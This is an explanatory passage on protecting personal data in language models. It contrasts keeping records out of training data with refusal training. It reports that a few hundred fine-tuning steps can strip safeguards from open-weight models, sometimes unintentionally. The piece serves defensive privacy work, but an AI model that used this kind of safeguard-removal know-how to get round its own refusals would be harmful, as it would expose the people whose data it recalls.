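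For confidential records, a developer can combine minimization with controlled access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter dangerous knowledge out of a model it hosts and let trusted users reach that knowledge through a separate database. A clinic could likewise keep patient letters out of the training data and store them in a database. The model would look up a letter only for staff with permission to read it, and the clinic could delete the letter later. Once the details are in the weights, which every user queries, the clinic can't restrict who has access to them or delete them.

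### Models with public weights

Refusal training is weakest when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can train the model further without the developer's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which at most a few hundred training steps undid safeguards added after pretraining. Users may also undo safeguards unintentionally. In Zhang and Mireshghallah's experiment, the models recalled more addresses after training unrelated to email.

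A company that hosts its own model can respond to a leak by retraining the model to refuse or by limiting how many requests one person can make. The publisher of an open model has to rely much more on what it did before training, so it has more reason to check a sample of the filtered text by hand and to retest what the model recalls after the kinds of further training users are likely to do.

Data minimization doesn't cover what a model infers about people or finds through search. A model can be trained to decline these requests, but whoever runs an open model can remove that training, so open models may have no lasting protection against either use.
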